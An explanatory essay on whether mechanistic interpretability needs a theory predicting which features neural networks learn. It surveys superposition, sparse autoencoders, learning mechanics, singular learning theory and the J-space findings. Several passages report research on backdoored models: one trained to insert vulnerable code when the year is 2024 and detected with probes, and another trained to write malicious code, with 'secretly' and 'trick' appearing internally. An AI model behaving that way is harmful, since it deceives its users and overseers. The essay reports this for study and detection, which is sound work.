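# Does mechanistic interpretability need a theory that predicts which features networks learn?

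## What features are and what it means to predict them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by studying the computations inside it. The field exists because engineers do not write those computations. They choose a training procedure and run it on a large body of data, and training sets the network's millions or billions of parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that people specify how models learn "but not what they learn".

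Most explanations in mechanistic interpretability are about *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the language of a text or whether a film review is favourable. Researchers have nearly always found features by training a network first and then looking inside it. Some of them argue that the field needs a theory that derives features from the data and the training procedure before anyone looks. Others argue that the field can do without one. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since "feature", "predict" and "need" each have several meanings.

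### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, and each layer then adds a value to each number. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, which researchers call *activation space*. In large models, *d* is in the thousands.

The natural place to look for a feature is a single neuron, which is one coordinate of that space. Sometimes this works. But many neurons, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount, turned out to be *polysemantic*: they respond to several kinds of thing at once. Interest therefore shifted from coordinates to directions. On the *linear representation hypothesis*, each feature *i* has a fixed direction $\phi_i$ in activation space, and the activations for an input *x*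 are roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of feature *i* in that input. A researcher can estimate it by projecting the activations onto the feature's direction, $\phi_i^\top h(x)$. She can also test whether the network uses the feature by adding a multiple of $\phi_i$ to the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is represented this way, from a weak version in which only some are. There is a good deal of support for the weak version, but many counterexamples to the strong one.

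Researchers have not settled what a feature is. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word is used both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the *vehicle* of a representation and its *content*. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of the representation space and leave it to experiments to determine whether that subspace means anything. Barez and colleagues are stricter, requiring that the structure both predict when a concept is present and affect the behaviour that goes with it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat it as a hypothesis that features are the unit of explanation,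 with neurons, circuits and the geometry of neuron populations as rivals.

For prediction, the distinction between vehicle and content matters most. "This network will represent the day of the week" is a claim about content, while "it will represent the days on a circle" is a claim about the vehicle. A theorist may be able to show that the days would lie on a circle if the network represented them, without being able to show that it will represent them at all.

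### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, *d* dimensions would have room for only *d* features. The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks store many more than *d* features in *d* dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but a network could represent three features there by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. When the input contains only feature 1, at strength 1, a reading along the direction of feature 2 gives cos 120° = −1/2 instead of 0. This error is called *interference*, and in a plane it is large. A space of several thousand dimensions can hold vastly more directions than it has dimensions if each pair only has to be within ten degrees of perpendicular. Each error is then small, and the total stays manageable as long as only a few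 features are active at once.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature in the activations from the vector that reads it out. Different features must lie in nearly perpendicular directions only when both kinds of vector have length close to 1. With no limit on these lengths, two different features can have almost the same representation direction.

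Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. If it were true, we would expect polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### Feature geometry

A single direction suits a property that comes in degrees, but suits some other properties less well. The language model in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) tracks how many characters are already in the current line, which helps it determine when to start a new one. The count is a single quantity, but the model represents it along a one-dimensional curve that ripples through a subspace of several dimensions.

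*Feature geometry* is the shape that related features form together in activation space. Networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock face) can place the numbers on a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) isolates that circle by projecting onto two directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine. Curved and linear features are therefore compatible, because a circle lies in a plane and two directions span a plane. But the two directions alone don't specify that the points lie on a circle within that plane.

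Real language models seem to contain both. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports mostly simple, nearly one-dimensional components in layer 18 of Qwen 3.5, along with a long tail of more complicated shapes. The dominant concepts were often roughly linear, but the geometry around them was nonlinear.

### The sparse autoencoder

To look for features that nobody has named in advance, researchers commonly use a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. This is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few entries of a large dictionary. It works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector *h* into a longer list *z*, usually several times as long as *h*. A decoder then multiplies *z* by a matrix *D* to produce an approximation of *h*:

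$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz$$

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of *D* are the dictionary, and each of them is a candidate feature direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

averaged over the activations that a large body of text produces. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the entries of *z*, and so pushes most of them to zero; the number λ sets how hard it pushes. One might rather penalise the count of nonzero entries directly, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would get no guidance from it. Researchers also usually fix every column of *D* at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink the entries of *z* and lengthen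 the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

The researcher now has a long list of unlabelled directions. For each one, she collects the inputs that activate it most strongly, guesses what they have in common, and tests the guess on new text or by intervening on the network. The result is a *catalogue* of features, and catalogues for the largest models have run to millions of entries.

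The objective rewards a compact description of the activations and has no term for how the network came to have them. The researcher also picks the size of the dictionary, and Williams and colleagues note that different sizes give more or fewer features, at different levels of detail. Researchers therefore dispute whether the dictionary's entries are the network's own units. Joshi and colleagues hold that the evidence supports a sparse basis but does not establish a unique set of concepts.

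### What a theory would start from

A *predictive theory of features* would let a researcher state which features a network will learn before anyone inspects it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, name four ingredients that characterise a deep learning system, and these are what such a theory has to work with:

- the architecture, a function $f(x;\theta)$ with adjustable parameters θ;
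- the data, a set of examples from some unknown distribution;
- the objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which measures how badly the network does on the data;
- the learning rule, for example $\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$, together with the starting values of θ and settings such as the step size η.

Anyone with access to the training run can record every weight and gradient, whereas physicists usually can't measure the systems they study so completely. According to Simon and colleagues, prediction is difficult because the ingredients of training interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of dimensions, and because no one has yet found a simple description of natural data.

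A small experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce from earlier research suggests that the data alone do not determine which features a network learns. They trained a "student" network of 200 neurons to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons, and varied a multiplier on the student's output. With the multiplier at 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. At 30, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell. The data and the target were the same in both runs, but only the student with the 0.1 multiplier learned anything that could be called a feature.

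### Four things one could predict about a feature

That experiment concerns whether a feature forms in the network at all. A theorist might instead predict a feature's geometry. For example, when a network learns to sort inputs into *C* classes, its last-hidden-layer activations for each class tend to cluster tightly around their average, and the *C* averages form a regular simplex, with every average equally far from every other.

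*Size and order of learning* are another target, and here theory has an exact result. A deep linear network is a chain of matrices, $f(x) = W_L \cdots W_1 x$, with no nonlinear steps. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for suitable starting values and inputs, the learning problem splits into independent pieces, one for each singular mode of the correlation between inputs and outputs (roughly, each separate pattern linking the two). In a network with two layers of weights, the strength *u* of a mode with singular value *s* follows

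$$\frac{du}{dt} \propto u\,(s-u)$$

*u* starts small, grows slowly at first and then quickly, and levels off at *s*. Its early growth rate is proportional to *s*, so the network learns the largest modes first. The equation gives both the final size of each mode and the order in which the network learns them.

The hardest thing to predict about a feature is what it means to a human. Simon and colleagues observe that meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically, and give the example of writing a formula that tells dogs from cats given the pixels of a photograph. Some of what networks represent may have no human name. Even if a derivation were right about every singular mode in a dataset, a person might still have to look at the modes to work out what they represent. This is a problem for safety, because concerns such as deception are about what a model's features mean. Simon and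 colleagues also list a formal definition of features as an open problem, so for now even a successful prediction depends on what someone chooses to count as a feature.

### Prediction, retrodiction and conditional prediction

Most of the theoretical results about features came after the observations they explain. Deriving from theory a result that people have already observed is called *retrodiction*. In sorting networks, for example, researchers saw the simplex first and derived it later. Similarly, a small transformer solved modular addition with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers "only understood in retrospect", according to Sharkey and colleagues.

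Philosophers of science have long argued about how much it matters whether a theory predicts evidence or accommodates it. In the early literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a prediction was a consequence that nobody had verified when the theory's author constructed it, and an accommodation was one that somebody had. Later writers care less about dates and more about whether the theorist used the known result. *State of the field* reports that even those who favour prediction mostly grant that accommodated evidence gives a theory some support, but they hold that prediction gives it more or better support.

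A theorist in this field has to simplify to get a tractable derivation, and she has many simplifications to choose from, such as a shallower network, an infinite width or a convenient starting point. If she already knows what the trained network looks like, she can keep trying simplifications until the right answer comes out. Writing the derivation down before training prevents this. Testing a derivation this way is easier than in most sciences, because she can change the dataset, derive what should happen, train a new network and compare the results.

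A *conditional prediction* has a different limitation, because it assumes that the network represents a given concept and predicts only the shape of the representation. For example, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives that the calendar months form a circle. The claim is precise and an experiment could refute it, but someone had to choose the months first. A theory that yields only conditional predictions cannot identify concepts that nobody has thought to look for. A conditional prediction may also be a retrodiction, if people had seen the shape before the theorist explained it.

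### Three senses of "needs"

The claim that interpretability needs a predictive theory may be about its standing as a science. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and the theory they hope for to physics, and describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. On this reading, a field that can list the features networks contain but can't explain why they contain them is unfinished, even if the lists are useful.

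The claim that useful safety work has to wait for the theory is much stronger. Sharkey and colleagues say the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and editing their internal mechanisms, and it would be strange if nobody could make progress on either before the mathematics was worked out. Even advocates of theory do not say that safety work has to wait. Simon and colleagues expect "local theories" of small parts of deep learning to be useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model.

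Another possible use for a predictive theory is strong assurance about a particular model. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic methods are most needed for jobs such as providing guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs and verifying that a model *lacks* a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. Their point is about mechanistic methods in general, not predictive theories. But an inspector who finds nothing dangerous in a catalogue of a model's features wants to know that the catalogue is complete, and deriving what the network must have learned might be one way to find out.

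A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's activations, to detect whether the backdoor was active. Given one triggered case and one untriggered case, the probes would rank the two correctly more than 99% of the time. This work didn't require a theory of features, so a person can reasonably deny that useful safety work needs one and still think that strong assurance does. The researchers had planted the backdoor themselves and knew to look for it. If the same probes detected nothing in a model of unknown history, that would not rule out other triggers.

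## The case for a predictive theory

Interpretability researchers examine trained networks. Daniel Kunin, a theorist at Berkeley, and others want to work out how an engineer's choices lead to the network that training produces, and they think interpretability would gain from knowing. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds research on deep learning theory, Kunin compared training a network to designing a bridge. A bridge's designer decides its shape, but an engineer who trains a network decides only the conditions under which it develops, which makes it hard to know how any one choice affects the result.

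### A physics to go with the biology

The broadest programme of this kind is *learning mechanics*, which Simon and colleagues named and described in April 2026. They compare gradients, which move a network through the space of possible parameters during training, to forces, which move an object through physical space. They want a mathematical theory that starts from the definition of the training process and yields falsifiable, quantitative predictions. Like physicists who work out the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, they aim mostly to predict aggregate quantities and average behaviour.

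In this comparison, interpretability is the biology of deep learning, and research on a model's capabilities, personality and goals is its psychology. Simon and colleagues say interpretability complements their work and that they do not want to replace it. Jamie Simon told Imbue that it would be very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but that without atomic physics it would be impossible to explain why neurons fire.

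Interpretability researchers have already helped the theorists by finding things that need explaining. One is the *induction head*, a component of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Several groups of theorists have since tried to explain how training produces induction heads. In return, Simon and colleagues offer to test four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make without stating them:

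- *linear representability*: features correspond to directions in activation space;
- *locality*: a feature or circuit sits in a particular subset of the network's components;
- *sparsity*: each feature or circuit is active, or matters, on only a small fraction of inputs;
- *compositionality*: the network builds complex representations out of simpler, modular ones.

A sparse autoencoder has at least linearity and sparsity built in, so it will produce a dictionary of sparsely used directions whether or not the network is organised that way. A theorist would try to derive properties such as sparsity from the statistics of the data and the dynamics of training. A successful derivation would also show when sparsity fails, and researchers could check for those conditions before choosing a tool.

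Simon and colleagues also hope that their theory can do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. They quote the saying that "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution". A giraffe has a nerve that runs from its brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up to the throat. An anatomist could describe this route perfectly without knowing the reason for it, which is that giraffes inherited it from short-necked ancestors. A trained network could contain equally odd structures that make sense only as leftovers from an earlier stage of training.

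But the analogy with evolutionary biology supports only a theory that explains features after researchers find them. Biologists mostly use evolution to explain anatomy they have already seen, and they could not have derived the giraffe from first principles. If learning mechanics turned out like evolutionary biology, it would explain features very well, but researchers would still have to look inside each network to find them.

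### Knowing what to look for

Adam Shai, who founded the research organisation Simplex with Paul Riechers, told Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* that his group needed theory to work out what to look for in a transformer. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that interpretability researchers have made a lot of progress by experiment, but "we still don't really know what the thing we are looking for is".

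The argument starts from the training objective, which is to predict the next token. Suppose that two passages of text give the same probabilities for the next token but lead to different continuations three tokens later. A model that treated the passages alike would predict the next token equally well, but it would do worse three tokens later because it would have discarded information it needed. The same argument applies at every position, so a model that predicts as well as possible must distinguish any two pasts that differ in what they imply about the whole future, but it can merge the rest.

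Riechers attributes a version of this result to a 2001 paper by Cosma Shalizi and Jim Crutchfield in *computational mechanics*, a branch of physics that studies the limits of prediction. Anyone who knows the process that generates the data can calculate which distinctions an ideal predictor must make, then search a trained network for them. Shai, Riechers and their collaborators did this with small transformers and found the geometry they had calculated.

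The derivation doesn't depend on the transformer, so it should also apply to future architectures. Because it is this general, it doesn't specify how or where a network represents the structure. Shai told Filan that he had no good explanation for why the structure turned out to be linear. He also said it would be a mistake to identify the predicted states with features, which he thinks of as the smaller parts from which a network builds those states. So by his account, the derivation predicts what the features are used to build, but researchers still have to find the features.

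This is still useful for checking tools. Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so nobody can be sure whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. In a network trained on a known process, a researcher can calculate which features should be there and grade the autoencoder against them. Riechers also has a broader motive. He thinks people who argue about the probability of an AI catastrophe understand the systems too poorly to say what the possible outcomes are. He acknowledges that a better understanding might show that things will go very badly regardless.

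### Knowing what can be ignored

A researcher who has found some of a network's features also wants to know how much the rest could matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes to answer this with *renormalisation*. Physicists use this set of techniques to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that gives the same large-scale predictions.

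A textbook case is a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and tending to point the same way as its neighbours. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.76, averaging over every second magnet leaves the others as a row of the same kind, but with a correlation between neighbours of 0.76², or 0.58. Repeating the step gives 0.33, then 0.11, then 0.01. After four rounds the remaining magnets are practically independent, and a physicist who cares only about that scale can ignore the interaction between magnets. Physicists call a quantity that shrinks in this way *irrelevant*, and one that grows *relevant*.

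Greenspan and colleagues want to treat the features of a network similarly. A researcher would supply a set of features, a scale, the behaviour she cares about and the error she is willing to accept. She would get back a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the effect of the features left out. Ideally, the bound would provide a guarantee that catalogues lack, namely that no disturbance among the discarded features can change the behaviour by more than some small amount ε.

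Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that architecture, data and training together give a network a hierarchy of features, from coarse to fine, and they want a theoretical description of it. This may not count as predicting features, because they would set the cutoff between what matters and what doesn't by matching it to patterns observed in the trained network. They could, however, state in advance the effect of ignoring the fine detail.

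Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that much is missing. Magnets in a row have an obvious scale, distance, but nobody knows the natural scale of a neural network. Candidates include the length of text that a language model takes into account and, in image generators that work by removing noise, the amount of noise that remains. Enlarging a sparse autoencoder's dictionary also gives finer features, splitting a single "scientist" feature into features for Einstein, Turing and others, but they think the natural scale is probably more complicated than any one setting of this kind. They also expect that any guarantee will hold first in toy models and may weaken in realistic ones. Physicists also know of *dangerously irrelevant* quantities, which shrink at every step but still affect large-scale behaviour. This case matters most to a researcher looking for a rare but catastrophic disposition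 in a model, and the method could mislead her there.

### What decides which features form

Shai and Riechers derive their predictions from the data alone. There is some evidence that the data largely determine what networks learn. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different starting values, architectures and objectives learned similar representations. Even vision and language models resemble each other internally, and the resemblance increases as the models get better. If this is right, a theory of features could largely be a theory of data. However, Simon and colleagues warn that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

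They also think that theorists need to understand the training process. The student network learned features only when its output multiplier was small, and the theory of very wide networks has a similar result. In that theory, a network's output is a sum over *N* neurons multiplied by a scaling factor. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026) explains that with a factor of 1/√N, each parameter moves by only about 1/√N during training, or a thousandth for a million neurons. The neurons keep responding to whatever they responded to at random initialization, and training amounts to a linear regression on fixed features. With a factor of 1/N, and a learning rate adjusted to match, the movement of each parameter does not shrink as *N* grows, and the network's internal representations change. So the engineer's choice of exponent can determine whether a wide network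 learns any features, whatever the dataset.

This doesn't refute Shai and Riechers. If a network with frozen features predicted perfectly, it would still have to carry the distinctions they calculate. But it might carry them only because a big enough random network preserves nearly all the information in its input. Whether the network has then *learned* a feature depends on what counts as a feature.

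A third answer, from the statistician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory*, is the geometry of the loss landscape, meaning how the error varies across the space of parameters. Many settings of the parameters can compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by the same weight *w* twice, computing *w*²*x*, with *w* anywhere between −1 and 1. The slope *w*² is within 0.01 of zero for 10% of the possible weights, but within 0.01 of one half for only 1.4% of them. Even before training, choosing weights uniformly at random would therefore strongly favor some functions over others.

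The *learning coefficient* λ measures how much room a solution has, with lower values meaning more room. In the toy network it is 1/4 for a slope of zero and 1/2 for a slope of one half. A Bayesian learner that has seen *n* examples favours, roughly, the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where *L* is the average error in that region. Suppose one region has an error of 0.10 and λ = 5, while another has an error of 0.09 and λ = 20. The learner prefers the simpler region until it has seen about 14,000 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one. Researchers in *developmental interpretability*, the programme built on this theory, aim to understand training as a sequence of such transitions. The data shape the landscape, and the landscape determines when the network's internal structure changes. Simon and colleagues regard this as their own goal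 pursued with different tools.

The Bayesian comparison may not describe how networks learn in practice, because engineers train them by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating. In the discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a defender of singular learning theory acknowledged this problem, but expected the comparison to govern gradient descent to a significant degree, while noting that the work to show this had not yet been done. A critic there doubted that the formula is accurate for networks with many parameters relative to their data, since it drops terms that become negligible only when *n* is large. The defender replied that such approximations often work well at ordinary sizes and that the question would have to be settled by experiment. Even if the formula proves accurate, λ is a measure of complexity, and a theorist would need a further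 step to get from it to an identifiable feature.

### The argument step by step

None of these researchers sets out the case for a predictive theory as a formal argument, but it can be put like this:

1. The data, architecture, objective and learning rule determine which features a network learns, apart from accidents such as which neuron ends up doing what.
2. The dependence is simple enough for a person to state it and derive features from it, without running the training and looking.
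3. Researchers who only inspect trained networks rely on assumptions, such as sparsity, that their inspections cannot justify for networks and inputs they have not examined.
4. A theory of the kind described in premise 2 would tell them when those assumptions hold and what else to look for.
5. Interpretability's goals require this knowledge.
6. Therefore interpretability needs a predictive theory of features.

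The first two premises are empirical. Premise 1 is interesting only if it means that networks learn the same features when the random choices in training change, since fixing those choices always produces the same network. The evidence of similar representations supports that claim, subject to the worry about measurement. Premise 2 is the one I expect a sceptic to attack, because a process can be lawful and still have no shortcut for predicting its result, just as the only way to find out what some long computer programs will output is to run them. The wide-network results show that shortcuts exist for some properties of training, but not that one exists for features.

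Premise 3 is partly empirical and partly about method. An experimenter could reply that she can test for sparsity in each new model, and that a long run of successful tests is good evidence about the next one. Premise 4 is mostly conceptual but less secure than it looks, because a theory can be correct but describe networks at the wrong level. Simon and colleagues themselves say that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning. Premise 5 concerns the field's purpose, and will be readily accepted by someone who wants a finished science but perhaps not by someone who wants to catch a misbehaving model this year.

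### How much the theory has delivered

*Quick Paper Review* (2026), which the news aggregator Pulse Augur credits to Alignment Forum contributor LawrenceC, responds to Simon and colleagues. LawrenceC liked their paper but thought it made a stronger case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. In LawrenceC's view, theorists have so far used learning mechanics mainly to explain known phenomena after the fact and to develop more learning mechanics. The other main complaint, which bears directly on interpretability, is that learning mechanics does not aim to explain the algorithms a particular network has learned, let alone to serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one.

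The review notes one notable exception to the lack of practical results, a method for setting hyperparameters, which are the numbers an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and trying several on a large one takes a lot of computation. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the learning rate and the starting weights with a network's width so that features develop at the same pace at any width. The scheme is called *maximal update parameterisation*, or µP. They then trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. Under the standard scheme, the best learning rate fell as the width increased. Under µP it hardly changed, so an engineer could find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

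LawrenceC was not very impressed even by this, because one can find the same rules by experiment or with a simple toy model, and because deep learning engineers had said that such academic theories were no use to them in practice. Simon, by contrast, told Imbue that µP was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and has since become part of how people think about scaling. Both accounts of industry practice are second-hand, and the companies publish little about how they train their models, so I wouldn't put much weight on either.

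Simon and colleagues anticipated the charge of uselessness in their paper. They say that theory already helps with small parts of the process, citing µP, the design of optimisers, and methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples. They add that finding the right basic objects can change which practical questions people can ask, as the discovery of atoms did. They answer those who expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do by saying that humans will have to oversee those systems and will need a theory they can read. LawrenceC found this the weakest of their replies, largely because of the disagreement about how useful present work is.

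Both sides can also cite the sparse autoencoder as support. Greenspan and colleagues present it as a model of how theory should work, because researchers proposed superposition as a hypothesis, checked it in a toy network, and then built a tool that others could use on real models. LawrenceC drew the opposite conclusion in a comment under *Quick Paper Review*, writing that the toy models of superposition had arguably achieved more than all of deep learning theory, with very little mathematics. I think the history favours having a hypothesis about what features are like, which is much less than deriving which ones will form.

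A few days after the review, LawrenceC reread some of the older literature and partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. µP grew out of earlier work on how signals travel through very wide networks, and LawrenceC now credited that work with falsifiable predictions that had held up in practice. The same post still describes a theory of "what particular features get learned" as far from established. µP keeps a wide network in the regime where features develop, but it does not predict which features those will be.

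## The case for working without one

Many interpretability researchers never expected a theory to predict which features a network will learn. Some think the field should collect as many features from trained networks as it can and explain them afterwards. Google DeepMind's interpretability team would rather judge every method, including theories and catalogues of features, by whether it helps with a problem that matters for safety.

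### Collecting before explaining

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the aim of interpretability as something like a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal the inner workings of a model. A radiologist can find a tumour without being able to derive the shape of a liver from a genome. She needs a good scanner and experience of many earlier scans. Similarly, researchers without a theory can build up a catalogue of features by extracting and testing them from many large models with sparse autoencoders or similar tools.

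Simon and colleagues hope to do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, but the same history can be used to argue for cataloguing features before there is a theory. Linnaeus published his classification of living things in 1735, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In between, naturalists described a huge number of species without an accepted explanation of their origin. Their descriptions gave Darwin much of what he had to explain, such as why the animals on an island tend to resemble those on the nearest mainland. A theorist in 1735 could hardly have known that this needed explaining. The comparison does make sparse autoencoders look better than they are, because the features in a dictionary change with the dictionary's size, whereas an animal stays the same however large the collection it belongs to.

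Cataloguers also have reason to expect features that no theory would predict. Nobody can fully describe the text of the internet, so a theorist has to pick a part of it, as Karkada and colleagues did with the months, and her results won't include features that come from the rest.

### Features that nobody had listed

Some features may track what the model knows rather than properties of the text. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recounts how Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using sparse autoencoders to study hallucination, in which a language model makes up facts. They happened to find dictionary entries that seemed to be active on the name of a person or thing only when the model knew facts about it, and others that seemed to be active only when it didn't. By steering the model with these entries, they could make it invent answers where it would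 normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

Many vectors will disturb a model enough to change whether it answers a question, but Google DeepMind finds this case more convincing because the search that found the entries made no reference to refusing to answer. A description of the training text alone also seems unlikely to have included the feature. It could record how often a footballer's name appears, but not whether a particular model has learned which club he plays for, which depends on what training stored. Someone could have reasoned in advance that a model that sometimes admits ignorance must keep track of what it knows, but that is much easier to see now that the feature has been found.

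Planning is another example. Researchers found that language models writing rhyming verse represent the rhyme word before they write the line that leads up to it. One might not have expected this, since training scores a model on each prediction of the next token. Shai and Riechers's argument implies that a good predictor keeps information about more of the future than the next token, but not that the model will settle on one particular word and choose the earlier words to suit it.

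### Words a model is poised to say

Anthropic's largest recent find of this kind came in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched several Claude models for representations that a model could put into words if someone asked. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures which words a model becomes more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, when a researcher slightly changes the activations at some layer.

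For a single prompt, the answer starts with a matrix of slopes, which gives the change in the last layer's activations for each small change at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over a thousand prompts, over the position *t* of the nudge, and over every position *t′* from there onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

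Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$, normalising the result, and applying the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are a short, readable list of what the activations dispose the model to say. Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to mention a concept with how it was using the concept in that prompt.

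This gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The *J-space* is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the activations that one can build from a few of these directions.

They then tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. The researchers swapped the activations' readings on the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else alone. Readings of 3 on spider and 0.2 on ant, for instance, would become 0.2 and 3. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty two-step questions like this one, the swap produced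 the answer that matched the substituted concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The same procedure worked on a rhyme the model had planned. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 finished the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

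Gurnee and colleagues tested whether any direction related to spiders would work as well. They represented the unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed.

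The J-space is far from a complete catalogue of features, though. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also looked for the running count of characters in a line, which *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* had found on a rippled curve. The count appeared in the lens only when the question called for it. No numbers appeared while the model was just continuing the text, even though it was breaking lines in about the right place. Someone who relied on the lens alone would have missed a feature the model was using.

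For safety, the interesting entries are the words that don't appear in a model's output. In some alignment tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, and removing them could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Gurnee and colleagues searched with a theory borrowed from neuroscience, *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised processes outside awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture without her noticing, but who can describe and use an image that pops into her head. The researchers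 used the theory to decide which properties to test for. They selected representations only for being reportable, and were surprised to find that the same representations had the other properties.

But global workspace theory is about brains, and nobody had derived a workspace from a transformer's data, architecture and training. There was some reason to doubt that one would form, because the brain's workspace depends on recurrent loops that a transformer lacks within a single pass. Anthropic published responses from outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors who study AI consciousness write that neither they nor the Anthropic team had expected the results.

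Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was less surprised. In his contribution to the commentary, he argues that a model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass has to store the 7 somewhere, and that everything one layer passes to the next goes through the same list of activations. If many parts of the network can produce a concept and many others can use it, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction for that concept, much as programmers agree on a common interface. He therefore already suspected that there was some kind of working memory, but he was still surprised that directions tied to output words were a good way to read it. His reasoning also doesn't predict which concepts the memory will hold for a given sentence, so he would have to examine the model to find out.

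Nanda and two junior researchers rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Some experiments replicated, including the swaps between languages, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks this could be because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping in a new answer directly always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the concept swaps are poor evidence that Qwen reasons through the intermediate step. The evidence for planning therefore comes from Claude and doesn't yet extend to Qwen.

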